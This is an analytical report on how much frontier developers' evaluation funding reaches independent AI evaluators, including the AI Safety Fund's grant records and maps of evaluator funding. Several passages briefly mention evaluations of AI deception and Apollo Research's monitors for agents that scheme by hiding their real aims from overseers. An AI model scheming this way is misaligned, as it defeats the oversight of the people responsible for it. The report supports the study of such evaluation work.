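# How much AI safety evaluation funding reaches independent evaluators when developers control the channel

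## How the share is defined and measured

The companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pay for much of the outside testing of those models. They pay some testing organisations directly under contract and fund others through grant programmes or funds they helped to set up. Some of their support is free use of the models rather than cash. Foundations and governments also pay for testing. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much of the companies' money reaches evaluators who are independent of them, although this affects how far anyone can trust the results. The closest study so far, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, counts evaluations and traces their funders but does not add up the money.

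The share is hard to measure partly because different parties hold the numbers. A company announces a sum, an administrator knows what it has paid out, and only the recipients know what they spent on evaluation. People also judge differently whether a recipient counts as independent.

### What outside evaluation is and what it costs

In the simplest evaluations, researchers give a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a system can do in areas such as hacking or biology, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Others test for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the developer's safety procedures.

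OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of the model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI arranged such tests of long-running autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. In a methodology review, outsiders check the company's own experiments. For example, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss towards dangerous capability to estimate the worst case, then asked reviewers to criticise the work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure to run such experiments. In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks and score how much the model would help a novice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for deeper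 scrutiny, in which auditors use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and assess its practices as a whole.

Staff time is the easiest cost to picture. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deceptive behaviour, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months if all six work full time. By contrast, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. NPR reported that a voluntary standard for evaluators describes 20 or more business days as often necessary.

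Specialist labour is an additional cost. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that market rates may underpay elite human evaluators relative to the social value of their work. Computing power adds to the cost, especially when a test requires many long runs or retraining. Unlike labour and computing power, access to the model can come only from the developer. An evaluator may need an unreleased version, a version without safeguards, or the model's written reasoning, and none of these has a market price.

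Evaluators also have costs that no single project covers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a paper on AI systems deployed in Africa, argues that independent evaluation requires dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years, and that project grants together rarely provide these. So two evaluators can receive the same amount for the same test and still end up in quite different positions, depending on who funds them for the rest of the year.

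The price a developer pays for a single frontier evaluation does not seem to be public. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published define confidential information to include the terms of the agreement.

### The routes the money takes

Money and other support for outside evaluation travel by six main routes.

| Route | Who pays | Who picks the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The developer | The developer |
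| In-kind support | The developer, in free model use (API credits), computing power or staff time | The developer |
| Developer's own grant programme | The developer | The developer, from among applicants |
| Industry association's fund | Several developers, sometimes with outside donors | The association, or an administrator it appoints |
| Private philanthropy | A foundation or individual donor | The foundation or donor |
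| Government | Taxpayers | A public agency, which may also test models itself |

Funding is developer-routed when a developer, or an intermediary that developers set up or selected, chooses who receives the money or resources. It consists of contracts, in-kind support, developers' grants and industry funds. The AI Safety Fund, launched by the Frontier Model Forum (the frontier developers' industry association), counts as developer-routed even though an administrator stands between payer and recipient.

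A signed agreement is weak evidence of payment, so a list of OpenAI's assessors does not show which of them were paid. In November 2026 OpenAI picked four assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do autonomously. OpenAI had said a year earlier that it offers payment to all its outside assessors and that some decline. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, apart from the free model use it has disclosed. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said only that it had paid private consultants "in some instances".

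In-kind support also makes the share harder to measure. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing nonprofit, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts API credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An accountant could value those credits at the price a customer would pay or at the developer's computing cost, and the two figures may differ widely.

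When philanthropies or governments fund an evaluation, the developer no longer chooses the recipient but still controls access. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, an essay by a foundation that funds evaluation research, warns that third-party evaluators already face significant limits on access and that tighter security will limit it further. Government testers also depend on the developer's consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes. These agreements show that the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates its case when it says that AI safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select, but they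 do not refute its complaint about private evaluators.

Some arrangements fall under two routes. Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that CAISI's predecessor had picked it to help design tests. A government agency selected the evaluator, but each developer could decide whether to take the tests and whether to share the results.

Building a test and running it are also separate expenses. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests built by governments, by governments with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by developers for themselves. A foundation can therefore pay an outsider to write a test that a developer later runs in-house, and a count of who ran each test would miss the foundation's money.

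### Who counts as independent

For this measure, an independent evaluator is an organisation that tests a developer's models or practices and controls its own conclusions. No developer owns or governs it, and its pay does not depend on what it finds. Others define the term differently.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that an evaluator working inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with it. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which NPR noted also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. Accenture would probably fail the letter's condition, though it could meet the looser definition.

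Control over conclusions is harder to establish than ownership. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which of its staff they may interview. An evaluator could then control what its report concludes but still have seen only the evidence the developer allowed. Even if a contract rules out fees that depend on results, the evaluator will still hope for another contract. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that evaluators have a reason to be lenient when companies can shop around.

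*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) would judge independence by looking beyond an evaluator's contracts to its people and donors. It points to board members and advisers who recur across the Forum's twelve member organisations, people who have worked for developers and foundations, and the effective altruism money that funded the growth of many of these groups. These ties are real, but excluding everyone who has them might leave very few evaluators to pay. The field has only a few dozen organisations, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

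### The pass-through share

The pass-through share is the part of an announced sum that reaches independent evaluators for evaluation work. Let $P$ be the sum announced, $D$ the part of it that the funder has actually paid out, $E$ the part of $D$ that went on evaluation, and $I$ the part of $E$ that reached independent evaluators. Then

$$\frac{I}{P} = \frac{D}{P} \times \frac{E}{D} \times \frac{I}{E}$$

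The $D$s and $E$s cancel, so only $I$ and $P$ are needed to calculate the share. The longer form shows where money is lost. A low $D/P$ means the funder has not paid what it announced. A low $E/D$ means the money went to administration or other research, and a low $I/E$ means the money went to evaluation by organisations that fail the test of independence.

In an invented example, developers announce a fund of 10 million dollars and pay out 8 million. Of that 8 million, 4 million goes to evaluation and the rest to administration and general safety research. Of that 4 million, independent evaluators receive 3 million. The factors are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.75, which multiply to a pass-through share of 30%.

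Suppose the 4 million went in equal parts to four recipients, none of them owned by a developer. The first is a security firm whose report the developer may rewrite. The second is a consultancy that controls its own report but also sells the developer's products. The third is a nonprofit that does not sell the developer's products, but its director used to work for the developer. The fourth is a university group with no ties to the developer.

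| Test of independence | Recipients that pass | $I$ (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer owns the evaluator | All four | 4 | 40% |
| The evaluator also controls its conclusions, and its pay does not depend on them | Consultancy, nonprofit, university group | 3 | 30% |
| It also has no other significant business with the developer | Nonprofit, university group | 2 | 20% |
| Its leaders also have no past ties to the developer | University group | 1 | 10% |

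Every row uses the same payments. The choice of test can change the pass-through share by a factor of four, so a share quoted without its test is incomplete.

Deciding what counts as evaluation ($E$) also takes judgement. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund with five accounts: core verification, a reserve for replication and retesting, shared methods and new entrants, public reporting, and administration. The verification account and the reserve plainly pay for evaluation. Training new evaluators may or may not count. It is also unclear whether Goodfire's current work for OpenAI counts, since its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for people inside the company. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

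Even when records are incomplete, any known factor sets a ceiling on the share, because none of the three factors can exceed 1 as long as $D$, $E$ and $I$ are all parts of the same announced sum. If we know only that the invented fund paid out 8 of its 10 million, the share cannot be above 80%. If we also know that half of the payments went to evaluation, the ceiling drops to 40%, whichever test of independence is used. Dates also matter, because a five-year pledge will show a low $D/P$ after one year even if the funder is paying on schedule.

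### Dependence and counts of evaluations

The dependence share is the part of an evaluator's income that comes from the developers it evaluates. Unlike the pass-through share, it describes an organisation rather than a pot of money. Suppose the invented university group has an income of 20 million and the nonprofit 2 million. Each received 1 million from the fund, so each adds the same amount to the pass-through share. But the university group gets 5% of its income from developers and the nonprofit gets 50%, so the nonprofit has far more to lose from an unwelcome finding.

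The two figures can move in opposite directions. If every evaluator followed METR and refused developers' cash, the pass-through share of a cash fund would fall to zero while the evaluators' financial independence rose. A low share is a problem only if the evaluators wanted the money and had no other source. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain the field, which suggests that many evaluators are in that position.

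*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations it mapped from system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. The other 32% doesn't measure outsiders' share of the funding, because a short benchmark run and a four-month investigation can each appear as one entry, and an outsider may have done the work unpaid.

### Why total spending is unknown

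The announced sum is a convenient denominator because it is public. A more complete measure would divide the money that reaches independent evaluators by everything developers spend on safety evaluation, including the tests they run themselves. No such total appears to be public for any developer, and even a developer would find it hard to calculate, because the same engineers and computers serve training, product testing and safety testing. One test run may show both that a model is good at finding software flaws and that it is dangerous for that reason, and there is no agreed rule for dividing the cost of that run between product testing and safety testing.

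Company-wide accounts are too coarse to show how much a developer spends on safety tests. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That total would be the same whether safety tests made up 1% of it (about $90 million) or 0.1% (about $9 million). Unless a law requires a developer to publish the breakdown, the developer decides whether anyone sees it.

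The choice of denominator can greatly change the share. In the invented example, independent evaluators received 3 million dollars, or 30% of the announced fund. If the same developers had also spent 290 million dollars testing their own models, that 3 million would be 1% of the combined total.

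## Grant records: the AI Safety Fund from announcement to recipients

The AI Safety Fund is the best place to apply the pass-through formula to real funding data, because the Frontier Model Forum has published what the fund raised and what it awarded in each round. It should also be a favourable case, since the Forum said at the fund's launch on 25 October 2023 that the primary focus would be new evaluations and techniques for red teaming (probing a system for harmful behaviour).

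Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, financed the AI Safety Fund together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the total at over $10 million without separating the companies' contributions from the philanthropists'. Earlier that year, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their models, and the Forum called the fund an important part of fulfilling that commitment.

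### Two rounds of grants

AI developers were involved in the fund from the start, although a separate organisation ran it. The Forum named the Meridian Institute as administrator, with an advisory committee of outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), the institute said it would work in partnership with the Forum and draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies.

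The first round, in April 2024, had no open competition. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* said the money would go to "solicited grantees" working on new ways to evaluate frontier models. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each.

That announcement also limited the grants to research on deployed models, meaning those that developers had already released. A recipient could build a test that someone later ran on an unreleased model, but the fund would not pay for the pre-release assessment itself. If only pre-release assessments count as evaluation, the fund's pass-through share is therefore about zero. The calculation below uses a broader definition that includes building tests.

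For the second round, Meridian published open requests for proposals (RFPs). The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered roughly $350,000 to $600,000 per project. Its *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity had the same terms, and Meridian planned to fund 8 to 10 projects across the two subjects. A month later, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents and synthetic media offered up to $500,000. No project could last longer than a year. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy, and Meridian promised in all three calls not to rule anyone out for being critical of the funders.

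Proposals for the second round were due in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum awarded the grants in November and named the 11 recipients on 11 December, about ten months after the last deadline. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the round's total as more than $5.2 million.

### Who received the money

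The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists all 11 second-round recipients with their project titles. For the first round, the annual report describes two funded projects, SecureBio's and Nemesys Insights'. The report does not specify which round funded them, but both recipients finished the work before the Forum awarded the second-round grants. The Forum gives a total for each round but no individual amounts, so the table omits them.

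| Recipient | Project | Round | Evaluation? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Virology Capabilities Test | First | Yes | Yes, by its own rules |
| Nemesys Insights | Benchmark for bacterial bioweapon risks | First | Yes | Assumed |
| Ten others | Biosafety evaluations, methods for dangerous capabilities, detection of deceptive behaviour | First | Yes, by the Forum's description | Unknown |
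| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | Second | Unclear | Yes, by its own rules |
| California Institute of Technology | AI detection of proteins that mimic biological threats | Second | No | Assumed |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of AI agents | Second | No | Assumed |
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity | Second | Yes | Assumed |
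| FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Second | Yes | Assumed |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Second | Yes | Assumed |
| Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools | Second | Yes | Assumed |
| Nemesys Insights | "ICS" benchmark (probably industrial control systems) and a study of how much AI helps people | Second | Yes | Assumed |
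| SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Second | Yes | Yes, by its own rules |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risk tests of agents that operate computers | Second | Yes | Assumed |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents | Second | Unclear | Assumed |

Seven of the 11 second-round projects are clearly evaluation work, judging mostly by their titles. Apollo's is harder to classify because its monitor, which checks agents for scheming (hiding their real aims from the people in charge), could either serve as a safeguard on a company's live product or score a model in a test. Toronto's researchers study how models behave in groups, which may or may not produce a test. The California Institute of Technology is looking for dangerous proteins rather than testing a model.

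The last column depends more on assumption. "Assumed" means that the recipient is not itself a frontier developer and is presumed in the calculation to meet the other conditions of the basic test. There is better evidence for two recipients. SecureBio says in its principles for model assessment that it never accepts funding contingent on results and gives developers no organisational or financial control over its work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also rules out pay that depends on the outcome. These are the organisations' own accounts, but they are public, so a breach would be embarrassing.

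SecureBio would find it harder to pass the stricter test, which excludes evaluators that do other significant business with developers. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in their *SecureBio AI* review of 2025 that the organisation licensed evaluations to several frontier laboratories. It also gave laboratories training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which went into the design of several frontier models. They do not say what the laboratories paid. An evaluator that helped make a model safer has some stake in finding it safe, even if it earned little from the work.

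The named recipient of a grant may also pass some of the money to other organizations. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) presents the first part of Nemesys's bacterial framework, and three of the paper's ten authors work for a second company, Frontier Design Group. If Nemesys paid that company out of the grant, even a published amount for Nemesys would overstate what Nemesys kept.

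### What one grant bought: the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can help someone whose experiment with a virus has gone wrong. Written protocols describe how a procedure should work but often leave out how to fix it when it fails. A model that supplied this knowledge could help a medical researcher, but also an untrained person who wanted to make a weapon.

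Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Many questions include original photographs or microscope images, so a model has to interpret the image as well as the text. Testers can compare the model's score with those of human experts. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says that SecureBio made the dataset available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

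SecureBio's related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test illustrates such a comparison. Expert biologists answered questions chosen to suit their specialities, and SecureBio reports that their median score was below 31%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 61% for its model, the highest of 13 models.

The Beam report also shows how much control a developer keeps over a test that outsiders built. Beam's developers ran only the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, and warned that the result does not describe performance on the complete test. They count 279 questions in the full set, 172 of which need images, so the model was given 107. The Forum counts 322. SecureBio keeps some tasks private to check whether models have already seen the others, which might explain the difference of 43, though that is a guess.

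Companies outside the fund also use work that its grant to SecureBio paid for. Mueller and Donoughe report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks in model documentation or risk frameworks. Meta and xAI are not among the fund's listed supporters.

Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, have jointly funded a study that tests this more directly, in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with either a leading AI model or only the internet. The Forum said that an advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would first review the results, and that this review would determine whether and when they were published. There are good reasons for such a review when the findings could help an attacker,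 but it means that the researchers do not fully control publication.

### How much reached independent evaluators

The annual report describes the fund as a 12 million dollar initiative, so I use that figure as $P$, the announced sum. The two rounds total 9.2 million dollars. If the fund has paid out everything it awarded, $D/P$ is 77%, and the pass-through share of these grants cannot be higher than that. This assumption may slightly overstate the amount paid so far, because second-round projects could run for a year and the fund may pay in instalments.

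If no award exceeded the caps in Meridian's calls, the seven second-round projects that are plainly evaluation received between $2.8 million and $4.2 million in total. No cap was above $600,000, so $4.2 million is the most that seven projects could receive. The lower figure is what remains of the round if the other four projects also received the maximum, a total of $2.4 million.

Counting the Apollo and Toronto projects as evaluation raises the range to between $4 million and about $4.85 million, shared by nine projects. The lower figure assumes that the other two recipients, the California Institute of Technology and the Institute for Decentralized AI, received the maximum possible, $1.2 million together. The upper figure assumes that the California Institute of Technology received $350,000, the minimum in the biosecurity call, and that the Institute for Decentralized AI received almost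 nothing, since the call on agents set no minimum.

The Forum describes the whole first round as work on evaluation methods or closely related problems, but its annual report leaves out ten of the recipients. The sizes of the grants to SecureBio and Nemesys are also unknown, so a strict lower bound has to exclude the round's entire $4 million. The table counts every named recipient as passing the basic test of independence, and its last two rows count the other ten as passing too.

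| What counts | First round (millions of dollars) | Second round (millions of dollars) | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the published totals and caps guarantee | 0 | at least 2.8 | at least 23% |
| All of the first round, and the seven clear projects in the second | 4 | 2.8 to 4.2 | 57% to 68% |
| All of the first round, and nine projects in the second | 4 | 4.0 to 4.85 | 67% to 74% |

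The most important missing data are the size and recipient of each first-round grant. If all of those grants went to independent evaluators, the lower bound would rise from 23% to 57%. That assumption is probably close to the truth, because the fund approached these recipients specifically for work on evaluation methods. The share is therefore more likely to be between 57% and 74% than near 23%.

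Other choices matter less. Dividing by the $10 million originally announced gives a range of 28% to 89%. SecureBio might not qualify under the stricter test of independence, which would lower the guaranteed minimum to $2.2 million, or 18%, even if everyone else qualified. In her letter in the annual report, the executive director also writes that the Forum allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund, at least $0.8 million more than the total of the two rounds. The difference could reflect direct grants, such as the laboratory study, or loose wording. If another $0.8 million reached independent evaluators, it would raise their share by about seven percentage points.

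About $2.8 million of the $12 million lies outside the two rounds (the match with the lower bound is a coincidence). That amount includes Meridian's costs and whatever the fund still holds, and future grants from the remaining balance could raise evaluators' share. The Forum's financial summary lists operating revenue of $2 million for 2024 and $3 million for 2025 but no separate balance for the fund.

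These percentages are for the whole fund, and the Forum has not published how much of it came from the companies. If the fund paid every grant from a common pool, the percentages apply equally to company and philanthropic money, and only the dollar amounts differ. If the companies gave half of the $12 million, between $1.4 million and $4.4 million of their money would have reached independent evaluators. If they gave nine-tenths, the range would be $2.5 million to $8 million.

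Other funders do publish figures for what a company contributed or what a recipient received, both of which are needed here. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million in its pooled fund for alignment research. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, listed the amounts of its individual grants to SecureBio, which ranged from $18,550 for an online dashboard to $4 million for general support. Neither programme matches the AI Safety Fund exactly.

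### The move from Meridian to the Forum

When Meridian left, the fund moved inside the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum. An earlier version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described Meridian Prime, the Meridian arm that ran the fund, as an independent administrator. In the current version, the Forum says it manages the fund directly. All six people on the Forum's board work for member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

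The AI Safety Fund's notice about the transfer presented this closeness as an advantage, saying the Forum offered a "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could align research with emerging safety priorities. People who know what the companies are about to build can see which tests will soon be needed, and they may be able to help researchers get access to models. But they could also steer money away from research that might embarrass their employers, and outsiders would have no way of knowing which proposals were rejected for that reason.

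The list of winners offers little evidence of such steering. It includes Apollo, which looks for deception in models made by the fund's backers, and SecureBio, which publishes its own reports on models before release. SecureBio and Nemesys won grants in both rounds, so the new manager did not drop all the old recipients. The winning projects also fit the calls that Meridian had written. The Forum funded a wider range of work than Meridian had in the first round, but Meridian's calls had already covered research on oversight and authentication as well as evaluation.

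The list of winners is not enough to show whether the selection was biased, because more than 100 proposals competed for 11 grants and any bias would show mainly in the rejected ones. The Forum says it used a rigorous review process. It has not said who scored the proposals, whether Meridian had already ranked them when Meridian announced its closure, or whether the advisory committee was still involved. The transfer did not make the process less open. Meridian, the administrator more distant from the developers, gave the first round of grants to invited recipients, while the Forum made the awards in a round that anyone eligible could enter.

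The transfer also matters for recipients' conflict-of-interest rules. Apollo Research accepts payment for evaluations but refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from organisations whose models it evaluates. It published that rule in November 2025, the same month the Forum awarded it a grant partly financed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rule does not mention pooled funds, and Apollo may reasonably treat the fund as a separate donor. That position would have been easier to defend when Meridian ran the fund than it is now that the Forum, which has an OpenAI executive on its board, runs it.

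The Forum will have the most freedom over the money that remains. Unlike the second-round grants, any further grants will not have to follow calls that Meridian wrote. An earlier version of the Forum's page invited researchers to register their interest in future rounds. The current version has no such invitation and says the remaining funds will support "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no news of the fund after the December 2025 awards.

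## Maps of who runs and who funds frontier evaluations

The AI Safety Fund's records trace its money to recipients. Mapmakers instead start with evaluations or evaluators and look for their funders. Their maps cover far more evaluators than any one fund does, but most of the connections on them don't include funding amounts.

### The ICML study of system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to an evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Evaluators other than the developer ran about 166 of the 519 evaluations (32%), or roughly two per card. There are fewer outside organisations than this suggests, because the same evaluators recur across developers.

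Some of these outsiders also receive funding from developers whose models they help evaluate. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, receives such funding from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Support us* page lists work for OpenAI on developing FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. For Google DeepMind, it lists model evaluations in 2025 and a 2026 test of the company's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath.

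If OpenAI runs FrontierMath itself and reports the score in a system card, the evaluation counts as internal and OpenAI's payment to Epoch is no longer visible.

The links on a map also depend on how funding is defined. METR discloses free model use from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A map would link METR to these five companies only if it included in-kind support as well as cash.

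### What "more concentrated than chance" means

The study found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources repeatedly funds the evaluations, and that funding is significantly more concentrated than random allocation would produce. One way to test such a claim is to keep the number of funding links fixed, assign them to funders at random many thousands of times, and count how often the result is at least as concentrated as the real allocation. Suppose 20 funders have 40 links to evaluators. Random allocation would average two links per funder and almost never give any funder 12, so a real funder with 12 links would be strong evidence against random allocation.

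This is an easy standard to meet, though, because foundations differ enormously in size and only a few take an interest in AI safety. A lopsided pattern would appear even if no two funders had ever spoken to each other. A count of links also treats small and large grants alike. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a grant of $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 and one of $22.7 million in October 2026, about 325 times as large.

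Concentrated funding makes evaluators vulnerable, since many could lose income at once if a few donors changed their priorities. The blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that tests AI safety methods. Its reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. The fall may reflect accounting rather than the loss of a donor, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. Redwood still had $6.5 million in assets, equal to a little over two years of spending at its 2024 rate.

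### Why 32% of evaluations is not 32% of the money

Outsiders' share of spending depends on what their evaluations cost compared with the developers' own. If an outside evaluation costs $k$ times as much as an internal one on average, then

$$\text{outsiders' share of spending} = \frac{0.32k}{0.32k + 0.68}$$

The share is 32% only if outside and internal evaluations cost the same ($k = 1$). It falls to about 4.5% if outside evaluations cost a tenth as much and rises to about 82% if they cost ten times as much. Both ratios are conceivable. SecureBio's four days with Astra would have cost little compared with a large internal testing campaign, while Apollo's four-month placement at OpenAI would cost far more than an automated benchmark run.

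Evaluations funded by governments and foundations count as outside work, so even a correct figure for spending would not show how much developers paid. Any estimate of the developers' money would have to exclude those evaluations.

It can also be unclear which government to credit. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes who did what when AI institutes from several countries tested models together. Singapore led a multilingual exercise and ran all of its tests. Japan ran tests of its own and translated the dataset into ten languages. The US gave input on the cybersecurity analysis, but the paper records no tests run by the US. A map that credited every participant would count the US as an evaluator here.

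Much outside work never gets into a system card. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and released products, according to Brundage and colleagues, so outsiders can do them without the developer's help and the developer has no obligation to cite them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 outside sources on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. The 248 outside sources make it likely that system cards understate how much testing outsiders do, but they can't be added to the ICML study's 166 evaluations, because one source may contain several evaluations and the two studies cover different subjects.

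The ICML study warns that its network reflects only what evaluators and funders disclose, and calls for more transparency. Charities have begun to pay for better records of results. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of 400 members, for a public dashboard where readers can compare evaluations across models and laboratories. CAISI has adopted the data format behind the dashboard. A similar record of who paid for each evaluation would be more useful for measuring the share of funding that reaches independent evaluators.

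### Bak-Coleman's argument about charities

Joe Bak-Coleman's November 2026 map starts with the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. It connects them to AI companies, wealthy donors and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give money or time where it will do the most good.

Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which set up organisations that claim to be independent evaluators. He says staff move freely between all three. On this view, an evaluator that has never taken money from a developer may still owe its existence to someone who profits when the developer does well, so putting a charity between the two does not necessarily remove the influence. To make the structure feel less familiar, he asks readers to imagine it with BP and Shell as the companies and an invented charity,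 "Carboniferous Giving", between them and their evaluators.

He does not claim that any donor has changed a finding. His standard, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less if METR published every conflict in full. This is a demanding standard and a fair one for organisations whose main product is credibility. But it measures perception, so an evaluator could fail it without having softened any result.

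Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build the map. He says it is not exhaustive and invites corrections, so its links are worth checking against the organisations' own records.

### Three links in the chain

The link from investors to charities is well supported. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part, according to the company's announcement. All three also fund AI safety. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account of the movement, identifies Coefficient Giving as Moskovitz's philanthropic organisation and Tallinn as the head of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt has his own foundation, Schmidt Sciences.

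Charities also fund evaluators. FAR.AI, one of the AI Safety Fund's second-round recipients, announced commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the donors, so all three of those early Anthropic investors are connected to FAR.AI's income. Epoch AI lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million. That is nearly three times the size of the AI Safety Fund, though Epoch also uses such money for research unrelated to evaluation.

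Staff also move between organisations, but this is weaker evidence about money. Bak-Coleman's main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. Guidelight's biography of Hedley says he advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. The Stanford Review adds that he still advises the institute, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. None of this shows who pays Guidelight. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. This connects two evaluators but is not evidence of either one's relationship with a developer.

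AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. This family tie is closer than either of the ties above, and many readers would probably find it more troubling than a shareholding.

### Does the donor's stake matter?

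A developer that awards an evaluation contract chooses who will test a particular model, while a foundation that gives general support does not. MINT Research quotes a rule suggested by Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, that "auditees can pay but not select". Foundation grants meet that rule, since the company being tested does not choose the evaluator or pay for the work.

Foundations still influence what gets tested. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations required new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risk, so a benchmark for bias in hiring software would not have qualified. Foundations also see the results before they decide whether to renew a grant. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund whose administrator would pay evaluators for reaching milestones but have no access to their findings, because access might threaten the administrator's impartiality.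 No foundation works under that restriction, and it would be unreasonable to expect one to renew a grant without reading the work.

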